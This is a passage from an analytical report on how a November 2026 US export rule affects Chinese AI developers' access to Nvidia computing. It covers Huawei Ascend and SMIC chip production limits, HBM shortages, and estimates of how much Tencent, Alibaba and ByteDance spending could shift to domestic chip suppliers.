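Huawei trained the first of these and reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that it performed about as well as DeepSeek R1, then one of China's best models. China Telecom and Huawei worked together on the second, described in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025). These results show that Ascend chips can train a very large model from beginning to end. They are a weaker guide to what is typical, because Huawei sells the chips, China Telecom is state-owned, and companies seldom publish papers about failed training runs.

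The DeepSeek results in the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) show most clearly where the time goes. With the publicly available setup, the system left almost nine-tenths of its theoretical speed unused. Communication between chips took 52% of the measured time. Another large share went to the model's attention mechanism, which picks out scattered pieces of earlier text. Fetching these pieces left the chip's calculating units mostly idle, whereas ordinary matrix multiplication kept them more than 90% busy. The engineers made the same hardware almost three times as productive by rearranging the work and rewriting kernels.

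An example shows what this is worth. Suppose a developer wants to train a model that uses 17 billion parameters per token on 20 trillion tokens of text, and has 8,192 chips. Ignoring faults and the extra calculations for long texts, the training takes:

910C at 11.67% utilisation: 31 days

910C at 30% utilisation: 12 days

B300 at 30% utilisation: 4 days

A team with good software could therefore manage with the 910C for a single run of this size. But developers run many experiments before the final run, and the same threefold difference applies to all of them. The big companies' next planned models are also much larger.

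Utilisation can be low on Nvidia's chips too. One 2026 model reached only 21% on B300s, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. Even so, each B300 performed about 470 trillion useful operations a second, while a 910C at the 34% utilisation reported in *SLAI T-Rex* would perform about 270 trillion. The comparison is rough because the models were different, but it suggests that good engineering can make up for only part of the hardware gap.

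Alibaba's claims go further than these papers. In Ganglani's account, Wu said that T-Head's current chips can train "ultra-large-scale" models. But according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), which covered the same earnings call, Alibaba was already using its own chips to train the next Qwen model and expected them to fully support ultra-large-scale training by the first quarter of 2027.

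The two versions may differ only in translation, but the difference affects the 2027 budgets. If the first is right, the M890 is good enough and Alibaba just needs more of them. If the second is right, full support may depend on the V900, which enters production that same quarter.

Some evidence supports the stronger version. T-Head says that M890 systems have successfully run Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, two models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and 钛媒体 reports that this included training, on a cloud cluster of 100,000 chips. Neither account shows that Alibaba trained either model from scratch on the M890, and neither gives a utilisation figure. T-Head supplied only about a tenth of Alibaba Cloud's computing power in September, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that 钛媒体 cited. Alibaba may well be able to train a Qwen model on its own chips, but it has not yet relied on them for most of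 its computing.

Lau was less optimistic about Tencent and expects its next Hunyuan model to take longer. Tencent had been moving quickly until the rule. According to 卫夕指北, it released a preview of Hy3 in late April and the finished version in July, then a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the finished version on 4 November. The previews were four months apart, so at that pace a preview of Hy5 would have been due around the end of December. Lau did not say how late it would be.

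Lau and Wu could both be right. Wu was talking about whether a chip can do the work, and Lau about how soon Tencent can finish it with the chips it has. Alibaba can also design its chips, servers and models together, while Tencent has to adapt to other companies' products.

Lau said that computing efficiency in training and inference was doubling every year, according to Yicai Global. If so, a developer that loses half its training capacity could do about as much in 2027 as it could with full capacity in 2026. That would be a serious disadvantage against American companies, whose efficiency is presumably rising too, but Tencent's models would still improve.

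### Developers without overseas rental

Two smaller companies, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, best show what losing rented chips could do. Both face delays, but for partly different reasons.

Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, has warned that the time between its releases could double from six months to a year, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the week of the new rule, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

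Moonshot was already short of computing power, so the rule would make an existing shortage worse. In July it reportedly stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because it could not keep up with demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). The same month it was reportedly looking for more Blackwell chips to train Kimi K4, a much larger model (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). The 12-month forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but Moonshot could still rent below the rule's threshold or benefit if a data centre obtains a licence.

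Z.AI was behind schedule before the rule could have had much effect. Two people told Reuters that it had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of them attributed the delay partly to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added safeguards against it. A Chinese developer that can't collect those answers has to produce good training data some other way.

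The rule could delay GLM-5.5 a second time. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new limits on computing could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The loss of chips did not cause the first delay. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

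Better Chinese chips would help with the second delay but do little about the first, because they don't give a developer access to an American model's answers. The two problems can also make each other worse. Distillation saves computing power because the stronger model has already done much of the work of finding good answers. A developer that has to find them itself needs more computing power, which the rule has made harder to rent.

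## Can enough Chinese chips be made?

Chinese suppliers probably can't produce enough AI chips in 2027. China has plenty of AI chip designs but few factories able to make them, and the November rule has taken away some of the foreign production that Chinese designers still had. SMIC, a Shanghai foundry that can't buy the best chipmaking machines, now has to make most of the chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may run short even before SMIC's capacity does. The size of the shortfall is much less certain, because the few published estimates of Chinese output differ by a factor of four even for 2025.

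### From design to server

A designer such as Huawei, T-Head or Cambricon works out how a chip's billions of transistors should connect, then sends the layout to a foundry. The foundry spends months building many copies of the chip, called dies, on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. A packaging company cuts up the wafer and mounts the working dies next to stacks of memory. A server maker then fits the packaged chips onto boards with ordinary processors, switches and cooling.

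*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Packaging is harder to assess. China has large packaging companies, but joining a big die to HBM takes far more precision than packaging a simple chip, and one bad connection can waste the die and all its memory.

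AI accelerators compete with server and phone chips for the same factories. SMIC makes all of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, Kunpeng server processors and Kirin phone processors, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 column by a contributor who writes as 半呆君. Every advanced phone that Huawei sells therefore uses some capacity that might have gone to AI chips. AI systems also need other chips besides accelerators. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 contains more switch chips and ordinary processors, counted together, than accelerators.

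### How the rule treats Chinese designs

US export controls restrict chips above certain performance limits, but a foundry can't always tell whether a customer's chip exceeds them. Its contract may forbid it to study the design file, and the file may not settle the question anyway. The customer could also have another company package an innocent-looking die into something much more powerful. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with this problem by making foundries assume the worst:

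1. The foundry checks whether the chip is an advanced logic chip, meaning one made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a smaller one, or with transistors that are not flat. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology, and smaller is newer.)
2. If it is, BIS presumes that the chip exceeds the performance limits and is meant for a data centre.
3. Unless someone BIS trusts provides evidence to the contrary, the foundry must treat the chip as restricted, and needs a licence to supply it to a Chinese company.

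Until November there were three ways to provide that evidence, two of which were open to Chinese designers.

| Evidence | What BIS required | Chinese designers before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted designer | The designer is on BIS's approved list, or comes from Taiwan or certain friendly countries and agrees to extra reporting | Not available | Not available |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry packages the chip outside China and attests that it has few enough transistors | Available | Closed to affected designers |
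| Packaging by an approved company | One of 24 listed companies packages the chip and makes the same attestation | Available | Closed to affected designers |

The limit was 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For chips without HBM it was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS estimates the number by multiplying a die's area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into each square millimetre. For a 7-nanometre process with an assumed density of 90 million, the largest permitted die would be:

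30 billion ÷ 90 million ≈ 333 square millimetres

That is about 40% of the area of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that TSMC began making with a 7-nanometre process in 2020. A Chinese designer could make a useful chip of that size, particularly for inference. The designer still had to keep the chip below the performance limits, because a low transistor count only removed the presumption.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the November rule gives designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are in places where advanced AI chips require a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters also counts, so a design office in Singapore wouldn't help a Chinese company. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that the US had sharply cut back the route through approved packagers to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies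 in third countries.

The two closures in the table are based on these accounts and Reuters' reporting on TSMC. The rule may leave narrower exceptions, and a designer can still apply for a licence. But it can't apply to become an approved designer, because BIS excludes any company with a Chinese parent on the grounds that it might be pressured to misreport its chips.

BIS (2026) gave chip designers from Taiwan and friendly countries until 31 December to apply for approved status. Applicants then keep their temporary authorisation for 180 days. TSMC and Samsung will therefore be checking many other customers' status while they work out which Chinese orders they can still accept.

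### What TSMC and Samsung did

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, responded within a day of the rule taking effect. It told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people cited in the Reuters story *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026). TSMC will generally limit these customers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips that need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. It told Reuters it would comply with the new regulations and did not comment on market rumours.

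A 28-nanometre chip can't replace a modern accelerator because its transistors are larger and use more energy. Most leading AI chips use 7-nanometre processes or smaller. TSMC's conditions seem stricter than the presumption, which doesn't normally apply to 28-nanometre chips. TSMC may want to avoid making a part that someone later builds into a restricted product.

TSMC will also check customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including when orders come through subsidiaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan or Southeast Asia. These checks could also delay lawful orders. Morales (2026) pointed out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old, and that the rule threatens Chinese chips for phones, televisions and cars.

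The *Financial Times* reported on 19 November that Samsung had also suspended some chip shipments to Chinese customers. Samsung is both a foundry and one of the 24 approved packagers, so until that week it could make a Chinese chip, package it and vouch for it. Several smaller Korean packagers on the list, including Nepes and SFA Semicon, may also lose Chinese work.

Nobody has published how many AI chips this removes from China's supply. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre technology before 19 November, but Reuters couldn't verify the arrangements. 半呆君 had written in July that TSMC was already closed to them, so the lost volume may be small. Wafers take months to finish, so the loss will affect buyers mainly in 2027.

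### Which suppliers are exposed

The three companies' main Chinese suppliers depend on foreign foundries to very different degrees. The table uses 半呆君's account of who makes the chips, except where Reuters is the source.

| Supplier | Buyer | Foundry | Exposure to the foundry provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Tencent, ByteDance | SMIC | Indirect: more competition for SMIC's capacity |
| Cambricon | ByteDance | SMIC | Indirect |
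| T-Head | Alibaba | SMIC, after moving orders from TSMC | Indirect, if the move is complete |
| Kunlunxin | ByteDance, which was evaluating its chips | Mainly Samsung, now moving to SMIC | High |
| ByteDance's own chips | ByteDance | Not given | High if the foundry is foreign |
| Enflame | Tencent | Not given | High if the foundry is foreign |

Kunlunxin has been under pressure from both governments. According to TMTPost, The Information reported that Kunlunxin was left out of China's May 2026 catalogue of secure and reliable AI chips because it had relied mainly on Samsung. The November rule then made Samsung a less reliable supplier.

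The choice of foundry, which is unknown, matters a good deal for ByteDance and Tencent. A Chinese newspaper estimated that ByteDance's own chips could meet nearly half of its demand in 2027, but that would be difficult if the company planned to have them made in Taiwan or Korea. The Straits Times reports that the restrictions could particularly affect technology giants with in-house chips, but does not name any. Tencent would have the same difficulty with Enflame's chips. If SMIC makes the chips instead, both companies avoid the US licence requirement but have to wait behind Huawei for production capacity.

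### SMIC's capacity and yields

SMIC is China's only foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, is developing its own, but was still building up production in July, according to 半呆君. SMIC uses a process called N+2 for most of its AI chips. It used a newer one, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone.

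Li and Yang (2026) reported in *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* that some of the wires in the Kirin 9030, which is made with N+3, are closer together than those in an Intel chip made with 18A, one of Intel's latest processes. They still classed N+3 as a third-generation 7-nanometre process. Lee (2026) found in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that SMIC could now fit more transistors into the same space, but that the chip was much less efficient than foreign rivals.

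SMIC's main handicap is its equipment. The best foundries print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which SMIC doesn't have. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines, splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and exposing the wafer once for each. 半呆君 estimates that this makes a wafer take two to three times as long as at TSMC and cost 40–50% more. The exposures also have to line up, and a small misalignment can ruin the die.

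The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment in December 2024. A month later, it also restricted parts and software that make deep ultraviolet machines print finer patterns or align them more accurately. SMIC can't easily buy newer machines, and it will struggle to get foreign help with improving its old ones.

Yield, the share of dies that work, was just over 50% on N+2 in 2025, according to 半呆君, who doesn't say which chip the figure describes. This matters because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. A simple model treats defects as randomly scattered:

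Yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

The 50% yield figure presumably refers to large AI chips. If it referred to 120-square-millimetre phone dies, only about 2% of 650-square-millimetre accelerator dies would work, and Huawei could hardly have shipped hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips at that rate. If half of the accelerator dies work, there is about one defect for every 940 square millimetres, and 88% of the phone dies should work. These estimates ignore the faulty dies that designers can rescue by switching off the broken part.

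半呆君's capacity figures need more caution. The column gives a target of 70,000 N+2 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but also says that Huawei's 15,000 wafers are 43% of the total:

15,000 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 35,000 wafers a month

Cambricon's reported 3,000 to 4,000 wafers, or 9–11% of the total, imply the same total. SMIC may have had about 35,000 wafers a month to allocate in mid-2026 and planned to double that by December. If so, it could make far more chips in 2027 than in 2026. But 半呆君 also argues that the shortage will last three to five years, because a new production line takes that long to build. Doubling an existing line within a year would contradict much of that argument. In a December report on AsiaOne, Reuters said only that SMIC "has faced limits on expanding output".

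SMIC's public results confirm that demand is strong. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised prices, as James reported. Its revenue then reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). But these figures cover the whole company, including its old and simple processes. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun named power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers as the AI-related products growing faster than expected, so the record revenue doesn't necessarily mean that SMIC is making many more accelerators.

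### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a stack of memory dies with thousands of tiny vertical wires running through them. Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make nearly all of it. In December 2024 BIS restricted certain types of HBM, so Chinese designers have had to rely on stockpiles, Chinese producers and unofficial supplies.

SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million memory stacks, mainly from Samsung. That is enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Huawei shipped 812,000 accelerators in 2025, according to 半呆君. If all had been 910Cs, they would have used 6.5 million stacks, or half the stockpile. The true number was probably lower because the older 910B needs only half as much memory. Still, another year or two of rising production could use up the rest.

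China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is improving quickly. In September 2026 it announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM, the ordinary working memory that is stacked to make HBM, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). The two products it unveiled were LPDDR5X chips for phones and laptops. They suggest that CXMT can make good memory dies, but not that it can stack them in large numbers. Huawei announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips would use HBM of its own design, but did not say how much it could make.

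The US has tried to slow these producers down too. In January 2025 BIS found that its definition of an advanced memory chip missed some factories able to make memory for HBM, so it widened the definition, bringing more Chinese memory factories under the equipment controls. The new definition includes dies with more than 3,000 vertical connections, a feature typical of HBM.

Newer accelerators will make the shortage worse because each one needs more memory. One million of T-Head's V900s would need as much memory as about 1.7 million 910Cs.

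### How far the output estimates disagree

Jeffrey Kessler, then the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. 半呆君 puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at four times that number. Kessler was forecasting production, while shipments can include chips assembled from dies that Huawei already had. Kessler and 半呆君 may also have counted different units, since a 910C contains two dies. Even so, Kessler's estimate may have been far too low, which is a reason for caution in using American estimates to predict a shortage in 2027.

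Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total in 2026. TMTPost's columnist estimates that SMIC can supply 2.6 million AI chips to all designers, against demand for 4.2 million. The column doesn't give totals for most designers, but the shares of SMIC's wafers it assigns them imply rough totals for some.

| Designer | Period | Estimate | Basis |
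|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | Kessler's forecast; method not published |
| Huawei | 2025 | 812,000 shipped | TMTPost; method not given |
| Biren, Moore Threads, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX together | 2025 | 258,000 shipped | TMTPost; method not given |
| Huawei | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies | Company plans reported by Bloomberg |
| Huawei | 2026 | About 1.1 million chips | 43% of TMTPost's 2.6 million |
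| Cambricon | 2026 | 230,000–290,000 chips | 9–11% of the same total |
| T-Head | 2026 | 130,000–210,000 chips | 5–8% of the same total |

The last three rows assume that every designer gets the same number of chips from a wafer, which can't be quite right. 半呆君 also gives an upper limit of 500,000 chips a year for Cambricon, well above the result in the table. He or she says that Cambricon gets a further 30,000 wafers a month from a different SMIC process.

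The column is also a weak source because its author mixes statistics with scenes featuring a chip executive under a false name, and seldom says where a number comes from. Liang and Li also counted 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's capacity, but their commentary appeared four days after the column, so it may not be independent. There are even fewer figures for 2027, and most are companies' plans or their expected share of supply.

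Buyers' behavior is nevertheless consistent with a shortage. ByteDance placed an order with Iluvatar CoreX, whose total shipments had only just passed 10,000 chips. 半呆君 quotes an unnamed industry insider as saying that Huawei could not deliver and Cambricon had only just resumed supply.

### From wafers to finished chips

A rough calculation for Huawei's 910C shows how much depends on a few uncertain inputs. It starts from the column's 15,000 wafers a month and 50% yield, and adds these assumptions:

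- Half of the wafers go to Ascend chips and the rest to phone and server processors.
- Each die has an area of 650 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer could hold 108 of them by area alone, but because rectangular dies don't fit neatly around the edge, the usual formula gives 82.
- Packaging succeeds 90% of the time.

Wafers a year: 15,000 × ½ × 12 = 90,000

Dies: 90,000 × 82 = 7.38 million

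Working dies: 7.38 million × 50% = 3.69 million

Finished 910Cs, with two dies each: 3.69 million ÷ 2 × 90% ≈ 1.66 million

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Low case | Output | High case | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's wafers a month | 10,000 | 1.1 million | 30,000 | 3.3 million |
| Share used for Ascend | 25% | 0.8 million | 75% | 2.5 million |
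| Yield | 30% | 1.0 million | 70% | 2.3 million |
| Die area | 750 mm² | 1.4 million | 550 mm² | 2.0 million |
| Packaging success | 80% | 1.5 million | 95% | 1.8 million |

The estimate of chip output depends most on the number of wafers, mainly because SMIC's capacity might double, and next on how Huawei divides its wafers between AI chips and phones. That division gets less attention than yield, but Huawei could change it much faster than SMIC can build a factory. If Huawei gave up some phone sales, it could supply Tencent and ByteDance with many more accelerators within months.

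The calculation also casts doubt on the estimate of 2.6 million chips for the whole industry. With these assumptions, one wafer yields about 18 finished 910Cs. But making 2.6 million chips in a year from 35,000 wafers a month works out to only about six per wafer, or three if the industry makes 70,000 wafers a month. Perhaps most N+2 wafers go to other kinds of chip, or the true yield is much lower than 50%. 半呆君 doesn't show the conversion from wafers to chips, so the estimate is best treated as a guess.

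More wafers wouldn't help without enough memory. Making 1.66 million 910Cs would take 13.3 million HBM stacks, more than the whole stockpile SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025. In the 30,000-wafer case, Huawei would need almost 27 million stacks. Unless Chinese companies can make many millions of stacks in 2027, or get them from abroad despite export controls, a large expansion at SMIC would leave Huawei with finished dies but too little memory to package with them.

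The cancelled Tencent–Oracle lease covered 100,000 chips. If they had been Nvidia B300s, matching their computing power would take about 280,000 Huawei 910Cs, a quarter of the 1.1 million chips that the column implies for Huawei in 2026. Huawei could perhaps supply that many to one favoured customer, but not to Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance at once without taking chips from other buyers.

### Alibaba's case for optimism

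The best counterargument to this pessimism is Eddie Wu's statement that Alibaba's domestic computing is ahead of plan and that T-Head's output will ramp up in 2027 or 2028. According to Yicai Global, he expects the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips to come from T-Head after 2027. Alibaba will also buy more inference chips from other Chinese producers.

Wu knows T-Head's orders and production schedule, which outside estimators don't. He spoke on the day the rule took effect, so he could have taken it into account. He didn't promise that the chips would arrive quickly, so his statement is consistent with a difficult 2027 followed by a much better 2028. One would expect roughly that pattern if SMIC were adding capacity now and Chinese memory makers were a year or so behind.

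The forecast still depends on foundry capacity. If T-Head gets only 5–8% of SMIC's N+2 wafers, as 半呆君 reports, a large increase requires SMIC to expand, to give T-Head a bigger share or to make its chips with another process. A bigger share would help Alibaba at another designer's expense. In Yicai Global's account, Wu names neither the foundry nor the number of chips, so outsiders can't tell which option he is counting on.

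Tencent and ByteDance may not benefit much from T-Head's growth. Wu said its flagship chips would go first to Alibaba's own model development and to its closest partners.

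## How much money could move, and to whom

The reported figures allow only one estimate of how much money could move, about 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion), which is half of what Tencent had planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027. That estimate combines a minimum from one source with a maximum from two others. It is small compared with Tencent's other AI spending and tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue. Alibaba and ByteDance may well move more, but a good part of their money would go to chips they design themselves.

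### Tencent's 15 billion yuan in proportion

Tencent's capital expenditure (capex) was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, so 15 billion yuan is about 18% of that quarter's capex. The table lists other amounts from the company's accounts and earnings call.

| Tencent's spending or loss | Billion yuan | 15 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Capex, third quarter | 81.4 | 18% |
| Capex, first nine months | 166.2 | 9% |
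| Advance payments for computing, third quarter | About 86 | 17% |
| Operating loss on new AI products, third quarter | 15.2 | 99% |

The last row comes from Tencent's third-quarter results, which give an adjusted operating profit of 68.1 billion yuan, or 83.3 billion without the new AI products. Those products, which include WorkBuddy and the Hunyuan models, therefore cost Tencent 15.2 billion yuan in one quarter, about as much as it might redirect to Chinese suppliers in a year.

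These comparisons give only a sense of scale. The budget that Tencent may halve covers both rented and purchased computing, while capex covers mainly purchases. A year's rent also pays for only a year of computing, whereas a server that Tencent owns will run for several years. If Tencent stopped renting 15 billion yuan of computing and bought 15 billion yuan of Chinese servers instead, its capex would rise by 15 billion yuan but its total spending wouldn't change. Someone reading Tencent's 2027 accounts could therefore mistake the shift for an increase in total spending.

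Rental prices give a better idea of what the money buys. In late November an Nvidia B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, according to Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026).

One B300 for a year: $7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $63,000

Chips for $2.2 billion: $2.2 billion ÷ $63,000 ≈ 35,000

Tencent would probably pay less per hour on a long contract, so the true number may be higher. Matching the computing power of 35,000 B300s would take nearly 100,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. That is a large order for a Chinese supplier, given production limits, but it would provide only about a third of the computing power Tencent would have had from Oracle if all 100,000 Oracle chips had been B300s.

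### Why there is no total for the three companies

Calculating the total would require each company's budget and the percentage it would shift. Reuters gives both figures only for Tencent. For Alibaba, it says only that planned overseas spending was higher than Tencent's.

It is possible to work out a range, but most of it comes from these assumptions:

- Tencent's budget is 30 billion yuan.
- Alibaba's is between 30 billion and 60 billion.
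- ByteDance's is between 30 billion and 90 billion. The upper figure is a guess, and it is high because ByteDance was China's largest buyer of Nvidia chips in 2025.
- Each company moves between a quarter and a half of its budget.

Low case: (30 + 30 + 30) × 25% = 22.5 billion yuan, or $3.4 billion

High case: (30 + 60 + 90) × 50% = 90 billion yuan, or $13 billion

The high case is four times the low one, and neither is a firm limit. More than half of the money could move if the companies lost all access to Nvidia's chips, while less than a quarter might move if the US approves many of the rental licences.

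Even the high case is small compared with what Chinese companies spend on AI. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) puts the tech giants' AI spending at $139 billion, twice the previous year's. The range above is 2–10% of that. Reuters' phrase "potentially redirecting billions of dollars" is reasonable, but the shift would redirect only a small part of Chinese AI spending in 2027. The steady growth of budgets could bring Chinese chipmakers more new business than the redirected money does.

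### Who would receive the money

The three companies plan to favour different suppliers, and they own some of them.

| Buyer | Supplier | Reported plan for 2027 | Buyer's interest in the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Huawei | Remains its largest Chinese chip supplier | None |
| Tencent | Enflame | May get more of the budget | Tencent is an investor |
| Alibaba | T-Head | More spending | Alibaba's own unit |
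| ByteDance | Its own chips | More spending | Wholly in-house |
| ByteDance | Huawei, Cambricon | Purchases continue | None |

Of the three companies, Tencent depends most on outside chip suppliers. Its largest supplier, Huawei, also competes with it in cloud computing, which gives Tencent a reason to build up Enflame as an alternative. The size of Tencent's stake in Enflame affects how much of the money it spends on Enflame's chips it eventually gets back, but Reuters doesn't give that figure and says only that Tencent "backs" the company.

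Suppose that an order of 100 yuan leaves the chip designer with 30 yuan of profit after all its costs. The stakes in this table are invented:

| Supplier | Buyer's stake | Profit belonging to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei or Cambricon | 0% | 0 yuan |
| Enflame | 25% | 7.5 yuan |
| T-Head after a stock-market listing | 80% | 24 yuan |
| A wholly owned chip unit | 100% | 30 yuan |

If Enflame isn't yet profitable, Tencent could gain only from a rise in the value of its Enflame shares. Alibaba could gain in a similar way from its planned listing of T-Head in Hong Kong, because a larger order from Alibaba makes T-Head look more valuable to investors, though Alibaba would then share T-Head's profits with them. If T-Head's sales jump in 2027, investors would need to check how much of the increase came from Alibaba.

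Suppose each company moves 15 billion yuan from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers. Perhaps 80% of Alibaba's money would stay within its group, since Eddie Wu forecasts that T-Head will supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. ByteDance's share might be 50%, since the *21st Century Business Herald* estimates that the company's own chips could meet nearly half of its demand. Tencent's share would be zero because Enflame is a separate company.

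Alibaba: 15 × 80% = 12 billion yuan

ByteDance: 15 × 50% = 7.5 billion yuan

Share staying within the groups: 19.5 ÷ 45 ≈ 43%

This is probably too high for 2027, since Wu was describing a later period and a newspaper's estimate of demand isn't a spending plan. Much of the money would also leave the groups again to pay foundries, packaging companies and memory makers, leaving mainly the designers' salaries and any profit.

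In-house chips could cost Alibaba and ByteDance less than the same number of Huawei chips, because they wouldn't pay another designer's profit margin. But they bear the whole cost of development, which is worth paying only if they use a great many chips. eWeek noted that ByteDance runs AI across its apps, recommendations, advertising and search, so it probably uses enough. The more of its demand ByteDance meets with its own chips, the less Cambricon and other independent designers will gain from its shift away from Nvidia.

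### Will Tencent spend less overall?

Tencent's James Mitchell and one of Reuters' sources seem to disagree about the company's spending in 2027. Mitchell told analysts that cash capex had peaked and might stay around that level through 2027, according to Yicai Global. The source told Reuters that overall spending would fall from its 2026 level.

They probably measure different things. Tencent has been paying for computing in at least two ways. It spent 65.1 billion yuan in cash on equipment and buildings in the third quarter. It also makes advance payments for computing, which capex doesn't include. Mitchell expects the advance payments to decline now that Tencent has signed the long-term contracts it wanted, according to 卫夕指北.

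An example with invented figures for 2027 shows how both forecasts could be right:

| Billion yuan in a quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | A quarter in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash capex | 65 | 65 |
| Advance payments for computing | 86 | 20 |
| Total | 151 | 85 |

Cash capex stays at its peak, as Mitchell expects, while the total falls by 44%. Mitchell forecasts that prepayments will decline while cash capex stays near its peak, so the two must be different, although Yicai Global describes cash capex as "prepayments".

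If the Reuters source meant capex alone, the two accounts conflict. Tencent's capex rose from about 32 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8 billion in the second and 81.4 billion in the third. Keeping it near the third-quarter level throughout 2027 would put that year's total above 2026's. Tencent could also have changed its plans between the two accounts, since Mitchell spoke only two days after the US published the rule and Reuters' sources spoke later.

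Tencent is leaving prepaid contracts, which could reduce both its spending and its computing capacity. If an operator refunds Tencent for chips it can no longer rent, Tencent could spend the money on Chinese chips. But it has a reason to wait, because its president, Martin Lau, expects equipment to stay expensive in 2027 and become much cheaper in 2028.

Tencent began renting out more of its GPUs to other companies in 2026, and 卫夕指北 reports that revenue from this business grew by more than 30% in one quarter. If Nvidia computing becomes scarce, Tencent could also take back some of those GPUs for its own models and lose the rental income. That wouldn't appear in spending figures as money moving to a Chinese supplier.

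### Tencent's cash

In September 2025, Tencent held 102.4 billion yuan more in cash and similar assets than it owed. That surplus had fallen to 58.2 billion by June 2026, and by the end of September Tencent had net debt of 13.7 billion. Most of the latest fall came from the advance payments. Tencent's borrowings rose from 251 billion yuan at the start of the year to 380.1 billion, and in October it issued another $1.8 billion and 26 billion yuan of notes. It also reduced its share buybacks.

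Tencent used to have plenty of cash and now has net debt, but it can afford its Nvidia budget several times over. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were 84.9 billion yuan in the quarter, six times its net debt, and it owns stakes in listed companies worth about 505 billion yuan. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to determine whether Tencent spends 15 billion yuan on Chinese chips. Its managers may still want to improve cash flow, and cutting contracts that US rules have made unreliable would be an obvious way to do it.

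### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba's signals about its spending are mixed, mainly because they refer to different years. In September 2026 it set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032 (*Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*, China Daily, 2026). For comparison, Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. Less than two months later, Wu said that Alibaba might lower the target and that capex could fall somewhat, because computing policies worldwide had changed so much.

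The target is for 2032, though. In the same remarks, Wu said 2027 and the first half of 2028 would be Alibaba's largest phase of sustained investment, according to 钛媒体. He tied this to T-Head's rising chip output and said Alibaba would invest more actively in domestic computing. So Alibaba may build less by 2032 than it planned and still spend more in 2027 than in 2026. Its capex in the third quarter was 50.5 billion yuan, up 60% from a year earlier.

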